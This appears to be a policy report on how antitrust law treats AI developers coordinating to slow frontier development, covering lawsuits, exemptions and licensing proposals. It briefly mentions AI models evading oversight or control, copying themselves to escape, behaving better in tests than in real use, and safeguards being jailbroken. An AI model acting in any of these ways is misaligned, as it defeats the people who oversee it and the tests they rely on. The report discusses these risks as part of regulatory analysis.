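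A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Suppose Anthropic finds one that also works on OpenAI's models and sends OpenAI the details. This is probably lawful, because it helps OpenAI fix its product sooner and neither company has promised to sell less or develop more slowly. The danger is that the engineers also start discussing the next model's release date or price, so a careful company would limit what they can share.

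Several developers might agree to test whether their models can help a beginner make a biological weapon, using the same questions and scoring, with each deciding for itself what to do about its result. A common test gives customers better information and leaves the companies free to compete, so a court would very likely apply the rule of reason and probably approve the agreement. The companies could still lose if they designed the test to embarrass a rival, which is a good reason to have independent experts write it.

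If competing developers agree not to release any model that fails a shared safety test, they take a much greater antitrust risk than if they agree only on the test, because they have agreed to keep certain products off the market. They would have a better defense if the test were objective, an outsider ran it, and a company could release its model as soon as it fixed the problem. They could lower the risk further by only withholding a safety certificate from a failed model, but its developer might then sell it without one.

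**A joint cap on training compute.** Suppose the members agree not to use more than 10^27 computing operations to train any model before 2028. This is the riskiest of the four because it closely resembles a production quota. It applies to every large model, including one that would have passed every safety test. The members could argue that computing power is only an input and that they would still compete to use it well. But if they chose the cap to make models improve more slowly, a court would probably give that purpose more weight than this argument.

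Of these examples, the compute cap might slow a race the most, but a lawyer would most likely advise against it. The example that is easiest to defend in court would slow a race the least.

### Output restriction or safety standard

Lawyers disagree about whether a court would treat a pause as a plain output restriction or judge it under the rule of reason, as it would a safety standard. The argument for the first view is that a pause is an agreement between competitors to stop making and selling new products, and courts normally condemn such agreements without considering justifications. Holland & Knight think that even a compelling safety justification would probably not save an agreement once a court had classified it as a naked restraint.

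Cullen O'Keefe argues for the second view in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*. The Supreme Court has sometimes applied the rule of reason to professions' ethical rules, even where it might have condemned similar rules outright in another business. O'Keefe infers three conditions for this treatment. A professional body must issue the rule, the rule must not directly affect prices or output, and it must be meant to correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge a professional's work. He suggests that a body like the American Medical Association could forbid its members to build unsafe AI.

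A ban on unsafe AI might meet these conditions, but a compute cap would have difficulty meeting the one about output. A group of five competing companies also isn't much like a medical association. The rule would look more like a professional standard if it came from an association of AI engineers. The petition for pacing suggests that some engineers might want to join one, although their employers could hire others who didn't.

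The market failure is also slightly different. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, which fits O'Keefe's example. But the people who would suffer most from an AI catastrophe may not be customers, so informing customers wouldn't necessarily protect them. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. *Professional Engineers* weighs against this view, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. O'Keefe claims only that the argument is respectable enough to make in court, and doesn't predict that it would win.

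AI developers could also argue for the rule of reason by citing *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the case that Felstead quotes for the rule that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se. A college sports association had restricted how many football games its members could show on television. The Supreme Court still applied the rule of reason, because college teams can't play one another without agreeing on some rules, but the association lost. AI developers could say that they can't produce safe frontier models without common limits either. But they already sell models without such an agreement, and each would presumably deny that its own models are unsafe.

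Some people would apply the rule of reason more broadly. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Prosocial Cartels?*, Singh (2026) opposes First Amendment immunity for competitors that coordinate for social as well as commercial reasons, as in advertiser boycotts. She would have courts weigh the benefits and harms of each case. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. One of the answers it offered was that courts can already recognize genuine and narrow safety cooperation.

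That answer is convincing for common tests and shared warnings, but less so for a pause, because a pause narrow enough to look like a safety standard may not slow anyone down much. An agreement to hold back a model that fails an independent test has a reasonable chance of being judged under the rule of reason, while a general halt to training has a poor chance. Even under the rule of reason, the companies would need a justification other than the claim that competition is dangerous.

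### Buist v. Anthropic

Four AI subscribers have already sued over the calls to slow down. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first pacing essay. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and are asking for triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

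The plaintiffs suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). This is essentially the holding in *Professional Engineers*. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their lead lawyer even warns that AI could "kill us all" if private deals between the companies control its safety.

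The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Musk replied first, within about an hour. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs present the public nature of the exchange as a strength, since they don't have to prove a secret meeting.

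The plaintiffs also rely on the companies' statements about antitrust law to argue that the companies knew about the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

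Altman's full statement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, is less incriminating. He welcomed federal safety requirements and said that OpenAI could begin "the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption. That work could mean testing models or admitting evaluators, which a company can do without agreeing to slow down. Lehane's remark may be more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes actual cooperation, but the companies may have spent those weeks on something lawful, such as a common test.

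The main weakness in the case is probably that none of the companies' leaders named definite terms, such as a speed, a date or a limit on computing power. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit*, by contrast, received a precise request and carried it out. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by executives about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But its signers were asking for government support, and competitors are generally allowed to lobby the government together.

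The injury is also hard to show. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, explains that the plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that they pay the same monthly price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. This is sensible, since a chocolate bar that shrinks but keeps its price costs more per ounce. But the plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement hasn't yet affected the products on sale. To calculate damages, they would have to estimate how good the models would have become without it.

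Later events are inconclusive. The plaintiffs could present Anthropic's delay in pretraining as an effect of the agreement, but the company gave other reasons for it. METR's estimate that Anthropic was speeding up doesn't help the plaintiffs, but their claim could survive it because Anthropic might have moved even faster under competition.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this on October 27 (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By November 16, the judge had refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). As of early October, the court had scheduled the first case conference for December 23.

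In another lawsuit, ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A federal judge in California refused to send their claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That dispute concerned a company and its supplier rather than four competitors, so it is weak evidence of how *Buist* will end.

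If the plaintiffs get past a motion to dismiss, they can demand the companies' internal messages and find out what the working group discussed. If the judge instead finds no plausible agreement, the case will end without a ruling on whether competitors may agree to pause, and developers that want to sign a real pacing agreement will be no surer whether it is legal.

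## How a statute or an agency can permit competitors to coordinate

An antitrust agency can tell developers that it doesn't intend to sue over a pacing agreement, or Congress can pass an antitrust exemption, a statute that removes certain conduct from antitrust liability. Neither requires waiting for a court to rule on the agreement. An agency's assurance is easier to get, but it doesn't stop customers from suing, as the *Buist* plaintiffs did.

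To see how far each route goes, suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree that they will warn one another about dangerous behavior in their new models and that each will wait 60 days before letting a new model help build its successor. The warnings are fairly easy to permit, but the wait is harder because competitors would be promising one another to develop more slowly.

### Agency guidance

From 2000 until December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaborations between competitors. These included "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally not challenge a project. One covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 percent of each affected market, and the other covered research projects with at least three comparable rivals. Neither zone covered agreements that courts condemn under the per se rule, so even the old guidelines would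 probably not have protected the 60-day wait.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them outdated, according to Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now chairman of the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public for ideas about a replacement. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that RAND, the Mercatus Center and several other research groups urged the agencies to cover AI in the new guidelines.

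The agencies issued this kind of guidance in 2014, when they found that companies were reluctant to share information about hackers because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said in a policy statement that antitrust was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing." According to Mondaq, the statement covered technical information, such as the signatures of known attacks, not prices, output or business plans.

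A similar statement on AI would cover the warnings in the example. It might also encourage companies to test each other's models before release. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only models already on sale, and Felstead suspects that fear of antitrust scrutiny was one reason. But a statement modeled on the 2014 one would not cover the wait, because the pace at which a company develops its next product is part of its business plan.

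Guidance would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing, though Mondaq notes that a judge may find the agencies' view persuasive.

### Business review letters

A company can also ask the Justice Department about a specific plan through the department's business review procedure. The company describes the plan, and the Antitrust Division states in a letter whether it currently intends to sue. The division can still sue later, but it says it has never brought a criminal case after a favorable letter if the company had disclosed everything. The FTC has a similar procedure for advisory opinions.

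The procedure often takes months. But on March 24, 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer requests about the emergency within seven days of receiving the necessary information. On April 4 the Justice Department cleared five medical distributors to work with the government on getting masks, gowns and other protective equipment to hospitals. In July it told six drug companies that they could share information about their factories and supplies to speed up production of antibody treatments, as long as they didn't exchange information about prices.

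These letters show that the department can move quickly when it wants to. But the companies in those letters wanted to supply more of a product, while the three AI developers want to build theirs more slowly. The division could approve the warnings without much trouble. To approve the wait, it would have to announce that it didn't intend to challenge something close to an output restriction, and private parties could still sue the developers.

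A letter also applies only to proposed conduct, so the developers would have to request one before they started. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been discussing safety for several weeks by mid-September, and a new letter wouldn't cover anything they had agreed to by then.

### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to encourage joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a winning plaintiff can recover only actual damages rather than triple damages. A court can also order a plaintiff with a frivolous claim to pay the members' legal fees.

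No official has to approve the venture. A joint laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities would probably qualify, and its members could exchange warnings as part of the work. Just Security argues that the law rarely suits AI researchers, who need to share urgent discoveries before their companies have negotiated a contract.

The law doesn't cover the 60-day wait. As Felstead points out, Congress excluded agreements that restrict output and most agreements that restrict what members may research outside the venture, as the wait would. Felstead proposes amending the law to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, if they are temporary and open to review. Even then, the members would only get more lenient treatment at trial, because the law doesn't bar private suits.

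### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The 2014 policy statement didn't fully reassure companies, and Congress followed it with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the act, private companies do not violate "any provision of antitrust laws" when they exchange information about cyber threats, or help one another deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. Companies don't need prior approval, and the exemption protects them from private plaintiffs as well as the government. It also covers state antitrust laws so far as they are consistent with the federal ones.

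The act was written to deal with hacking, so it covers some AI dangers better than others. If one of OpenAI's agents found a new way to break into servers, OpenAI could probably send the details to Google under the act. A warning that a model gives good advice on growing a biological virus would be much harder to bring under it. The act also doesn't permit companies to exchange information about "future competitive planning," so an agreement to wait is clearly outside it.

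The act may also no longer be in force. It expired on September 30, 2025, but Congress revived it that November and later extended it to September 30, 2026. It protects new exchanges after that date only if Congress has extended it again. A House bill that would renew it was still a discussion draft in June 2026, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

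### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement for the national defense. The president must first find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs." The attorney general must then find, after consulting the FTC chairman, that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep a record, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

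In return, the members get a defense against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including private suits and cases under similar state laws. To use it, they must prove that they were developing or carrying out the agreement, and they lose it if their purpose was to violate the antitrust laws. Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, but section 708 is permanent.

The government used section 708 in August 2020 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies in a pandemic. Older agreements cover oil tankers and cargo ships that the military might need. These agreements help the government obtain more supplies or shipping, so using section 708 to slow an industry down would be unusual.

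The act might still cover the 60-day wait, because its definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, and Amodei has warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet. A plaintiff could argue that slowing American AI weakens the country's defense, and no court has settled that question. The dispute would reach a court only if the president wanted the agreement in the first place.

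### Two narrow exemptions and what came of them

Congress has also written exemptions for particular industries. In 1979 the Justice Department sued the National Association of Broadcasters over its television code's limits on advertising. The association dropped the code, which also had rules on violence, and television executives later said that antitrust law prevented them from agreeing on new ones. The Television Program Improvement Act of 1990 gave them a three-year antitrust exemption for joint work on "voluntary guidelines" to reduce the harm from violence on television, but the exemption did not cover boycotts.

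The three main networks published joint guidelines in December 1992, two years into the exemption, and agreed the next summer to show warnings before some violent programs. Congress wasn't satisfied, and in 1996 it required new television sets to contain the V-chip, which lets parents block programs by their rating. The exemption did produce an agreement, but a mild one, since the networks still competed for viewers and had little reason to give up popular programs. A similar law for AI would let the three developers recommend a 60-day wait, but probably wouldn't let them bind one another to it.

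In 2006, Congress let the secretary of health and human services bring companies together to develop vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures against pandemics and biological attacks. The companies could discuss the work at official meetings without breaking antitrust law, and the attorney general could exempt a resulting agreement. There is little sign that companies made much use of this. The six drug companies that wanted to share information about antibody production in 2020 asked for a business review letter instead, although it did not protect them from private suits. They may have found the letter quicker, or thought a private suit was unlikely.

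### The Banks-Schiff bill

The main proposal for AI is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. The U.S. House's companion bill of the same name (2026) has six Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

The senators present the bill largely as a response to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) argues that developers notice these attacks first but hesitate to coordinate a response with competitors. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that distillation had helped shrink the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. In testimony that Just Security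 quotes, he said that antitrust concerns had kept the forum's members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

The bill goes well beyond distillation. It lists six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
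- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or helps to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- weak security that could let outsiders into a model, if it creates a substantial risk of any of the above or the intrusion serves one of those four countries

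Companies could exchange information and help one another with these risks. They could also agree on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, use, development or training of AI. Before starting a delay, they would have to send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need a reply before starting, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

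The 60-day wait fits this description well because it is meant to reduce the risk from AI that helps improve AI. A cap on computing power for every large model would be harder to tie to a specific risk.

However, the exemption is an affirmative defense, so a company must prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of its action serving any other purpose. A plaintiff would search the companies' emails for evidence that an executive also wanted to save money on training. If the defense failed, the company would still owe triple damages. The bill would therefore reduce the legal risk of slowing down together, but companies might still face years of litigation.

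Just Security considers it highly unlikely that companies could abuse the bill. The writers advised the sponsors on the text, and their view seems a little too confident. The part on sharing information rules out price fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets, but the part on delays doesn't repeat this. The requirement of an exclusive purpose should exclude most such schemes anyway. The notices would also be secret, so customers might not find out that their suppliers had agreed to slow down, and then they couldn't challenge the agreement.

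Even with the exemption, the attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that violates the antitrust laws, but would have to show that the agreement was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. Those risks include dangerous AI development by China, so an administration that believes the United States is in an AI race with China could argue that any American delay increases that risk. It would have to persuade a judge, but developers would hesitate to sign an agreement that the government opposed.

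The bill has not become law. In September, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relayed a Bloomberg report that lawmakers had added it to the annual defense bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year, which suggests that the exemption was no longer certain to stay in. Lawmakers were still arguing over the contents of the defense bill at the start of December. If they leave the exemption out and don't pass it separately before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

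| Route | Who must act | Warnings | 60-day wait | Private suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Justice Department and FTC | Likely covered | Unlikely | Still possible |
| Business review letter | Developers ask, Justice Department answers | Likely covered | Unlikely | Still possible |
| Cooperative research act | Developers notify both agencies | Covered within a joint research project | Excluded | Possible, for actual damages |
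| Cybersecurity act, if in force | Developers only | Cyber threats only | Excluded | Barred for covered sharing |
| Section 708 | President and attorney general | Covered if part of the agreement | Possible but untested | Developers have a defense |
| Banks-Schiff bill | Congress, then developers give notice of a delay | Covered | Covered if they prove its purpose | Developers have a defense |

### The dispute over an exemption

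In his first essay on pacing, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." By October the companies had apparently approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some people who disagree about an exemption may be thinking of different requests.

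Ferguson was the first official to respond, on September 15. He stressed that he was giving his personal opinion and that Trump would set the government's AI policy. Mondaq quotes him as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let established companies cooperate. When companies ask for both, "all of my alarm bells go off," he said, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

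The objection is a good one against the combination, which Anthropic does want, but it is much weaker against an exemption alone. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wait 60 days and nobody else has to, they give their competitors time to catch up instead of shutting them out. The danger would return if the members' standards later became law and suited only large companies. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver."

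Stanley Woodward, then running the Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. He suggested that existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. He also said the administration was considering an update to the 2014 cybersecurity guidance. But on September 17 he said no company had asked him for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. This makes it less likely that legal uncertainty was the main thing holding the companies back, although Amodei's essay was only five days old and the companies may have approached the department later.

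Two enforcers from the Biden administration also see no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, says the law doesn't prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security." Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, says existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products. OpenAI's Chris Lehane likewise thought his company didn't need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

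Kanter is probably right about shared warnings. His argument that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products is less convincing, because a company that can test its own model thoroughly without help still can't make a rival slow down.

Many antitrust experts would prefer guidance to an exemption. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its contributors in November, almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would help. One worried about an exemption because industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that suppressed competition. Another argued that technology could make a statute obsolete, and that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. A third preferred regulation to an exemption because developers had already shown that they lacked the incentive to make AI safe. The Chamber picked the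 contributors and didn't publish a count, so their answers are useful mainly for the arguments.

One contributor pointed out that if the agencies issued guidance approving a pause because its safety benefits outweighed the harm to competition, they would be doing the kind of balancing that the Supreme Court arguably ruled out in *Professional Engineers*. The agencies could therefore use guidance to explain that shared tests and warnings are lawful, but guidance couldn't make a pause lawful if the statute forbids it.

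The Just Security article argues that guidance is a good first step but not enough, because it doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs. It also cites the risk of delay, since Congress took 20 months to pass a law after the 2014 cybersecurity statement, and AI may change a great deal in that time. This argument is stronger for an agreement to wait than for warnings, which companies could probably share safely under a clear statement from the agencies.

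### What the administration could do without Congress

The administration could replace the collaboration guidelines, extend the 2014 statement to AI and promise to answer developers' requests within a week. These steps would be consistent with deregulation, since they would give companies more freedom and require nothing of them. In April the administration pledged to help companies coordinate against distillation, so guidance on that seems most likely.

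Such guidance would depend on who was in office. The head of the Antitrust Division stepped down in February, and Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) names Omeed Assefi as acting head in April. In July, Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Woodward was in charge by September.

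Section 708 is the only route that could protect the 60-day wait from private suits without a new law. Trump would have to declare that AI may directly threaten the national defense and then sponsor a slowdown that he has refused to support. He might find it easier to sponsor an agreement against Chinese copying. Just Security describes a plan in which American developers would all release their most capable models only to trusted partners at first, giving Chinese companies less chance to distill them. The developers would have to coordinate, because one company's early public release could defeat the plan. For antitrust purposes, that agreement would closely resemble a safety pause, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products.

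## What licensing AI developers would require

A licensing law would avoid most of the antitrust problem. To write one, Congress would have to decide which models need a license, at what stage, what the developer must prove, who decides, how long the decision may take, and what happens to a developer that proceeds without a license. Several proposals that sound like licensing lack its main feature, an official who can refuse permission in advance.

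### The trigger and the stage

The usual trigger is the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can estimate before it starts. Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model learns from. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold of 10^26 that Utah's HB 286 used. With 15 trillion tokens, it would need 9 × 10^25 and fall below the threshold.

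A law could instead use a capability test, such as whether the model can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. This is closer to what people worry about, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A license to train a model therefore has to depend on how much compute the training will use, or on a forecast based on smaller models.

An agency could control a model's training, its use inside the company, or its release. Controlling only its release would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

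### One model from plan to release

Suppose a company, Larch, wants to train the model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the law requires a license at all three stages. Larch sends the agency a forecast of the model's abilities and a plan for protecting its weights from theft. The agency, which has 30 days to answer, finds the security too weak. It approves after Larch moves the training to a more isolated set of computers.

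Four months later, Larch wants its engineers to use the finished model for writing code. It must show that the model rarely breaks into other systems. Evaluators run the model as an agent 3,000 times and see no break-ins. If the true rate of break-ins were p, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent. The evaluators can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that. But if Larch runs the model a million times a day, a rate just below 0.1 percent would still mean almost a thousand break-ins daily. To support a limit of one in a million, the evaluators would need about three million clean runs, and even then the model might behave better in tests than in actual use.

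The law or the agency therefore has to specify how rare a break-in must be. In this case the agency allows internal use, provided Larch monitors every run.

Larch then applies for permission to release the model. A testing laboratory finds that the model gives beginners useful help with a pathogen, so the agency refuses. Larch adds safeguards, and the model passes a second test. The agency lets Larch offer the model through its own servers but not publish the weights, because nobody could recall them. Six months later, customers find a way around the safeguards, so the agency suspends the license and Larch switches the model off.

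If the agency misses a deadline, the law can treat the application as approved or refused. Automatic approval would let dangerous models through whenever the agency was short of staff, while automatic refusal would let officials stop a company by doing nothing. The length of the review matters too. The Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on most new drugs within about ten months of accepting an application. An AI developer could lose its lead during a review that long, though the risk would be smaller if its rivals faced the same wait.

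The sanction has to outweigh the gain from going first. A fine of $1 million a day adds up to $90 million over three months, which is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. Such a company might treat the fine as a business expense, which would be harder to do with a court order or the threat of prison for its managers.

### Why a federal license needs a statute

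Federal agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, and Congress has given no agency general authority to decide whether a private company may train or sell a language model.

The Commerce Department comes closest to licensing AI developers through its export controls. It can require a license before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national in the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended this requirement to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, just before most of it was due to take effect. An export license governs who gets access to a model, so it wouldn't stop a company from training one and selling it to Americans. But the effect can be wider, as when Anthropic responded to the June directive by switching off two models for everyone.

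Other powers are narrower. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to demand information about training runs, but that power didn't let it refuse permission for them. The FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers about safety, and any agency can set conditions on the models it buys.

If an agency claimed a licensing power, a developer would sue, and the court would have to decide whether a statute grants it. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reading. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency also needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, which would almost certainly include control over the training of frontier AI. The president would probably do no better by acting directly. In *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952),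 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

Even with a statute in place, a court could review whether the agency had followed it and given good reasons for refusing a license. Congress would also have to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to apply. Courts have been lenient about what meets this requirement, so an instruction to refuse licenses for models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties would probably be enough.

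### Licensing proposals since 2023

Altman made the best-known case for an AI license on May 16, 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed an agency that would license AI above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licenses. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous."

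The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework in September 2023. An independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Developers would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The senators didn't specify a compute threshold, a deadline or a test that a model had to pass.

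*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) explains why ordinary regulation might come too late. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly once people can copy them. The paper proposes safety standards, registration and reporting, and some way to enforce compliance. For enforcement, it considers requiring licenses to train or release models. Several of its writers worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the suspicion of regulatory capture is understandable, though their employment doesn't make the argument wrong.

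In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues doubted that the government could run a licensing system. They thought an agency would have trouble developing the criteria it needs to tell safe models from unsafe ones and hiring staff who can apply them. They also warned that licensing could entrench the largest companies. These objections are weaker against registration and incident reports, which don't require the agency to judge whether a model is safe.

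Both papers could be right. The danger may call for a license before any agency is able to run one well.

### The FRONTIER Act

Lori Trahan is now rewriting the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which she wrote with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The bill covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, have additional duties. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, have the most duties.

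Every covered developer would have to publish a risk report by the day it releases a new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to write a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it.

Very large developers would also hire an independent verification organization to judge whether the framework is good enough. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the standard is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that might cure diseases could therefore be allowed to carry more risk than one that writes advertisements.

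The bill licenses the verification organizations, not the developers. A developer that gets a bad assessment must say within 14 days how it will respond, and it can keep selling the model in the meantime. A large developer must also have a current disclosure statement to build or operate a frontier model. This is a registration rather than a license, because the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no safety grounds for rejecting it. The penalty for going without one is $10,000 a day.

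The bill's main power is an emergency order that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the training, internal use or release of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to do this by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by evading control.

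A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. The two orders together could stop a model for 135 days before any renewal. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so willfully could mean ten years in prison.

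This is a stop order, because a developer can go ahead until the Secretary objects. It is much fairer than the June directive, since the Secretary would have to describe the danger and say what would end the suspension. It would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk, which is close to what Beier and MacCarthy want. Officials might still avoid the procedure by giving another reason for a restriction, such as espionage.

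Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's new version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

### Amodei's principles and the superintelligence ban

Amodei's outline of November 30 would give the government more power over the same companies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, frontier developers would assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Agencies or licensed testers would examine it for biological, cyber and national security dangers and for loss of control. Officials could block its training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

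All frontier developers would have to admit embedded evaluators. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei compares this to banking, where supervisors work alongside a bank's own staff. The 60- to 90-day wait before a model helps build its successor would not apply to safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. An agency could also set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers such thresholds to a cap on computing power but proposes no figures.

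Amodei seems to want developers to wait for approval before releasing a model, which would turn the power to block releases into a licensing system. In June he cited the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model and argued that AI, like aircraft, should pass technical inspections before release, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The 60- to 90-day wait differs because it applies to every model that is much more capable and ends without anyone's approval. If an agency could extend the wait without limit, it would have a veto in practice.

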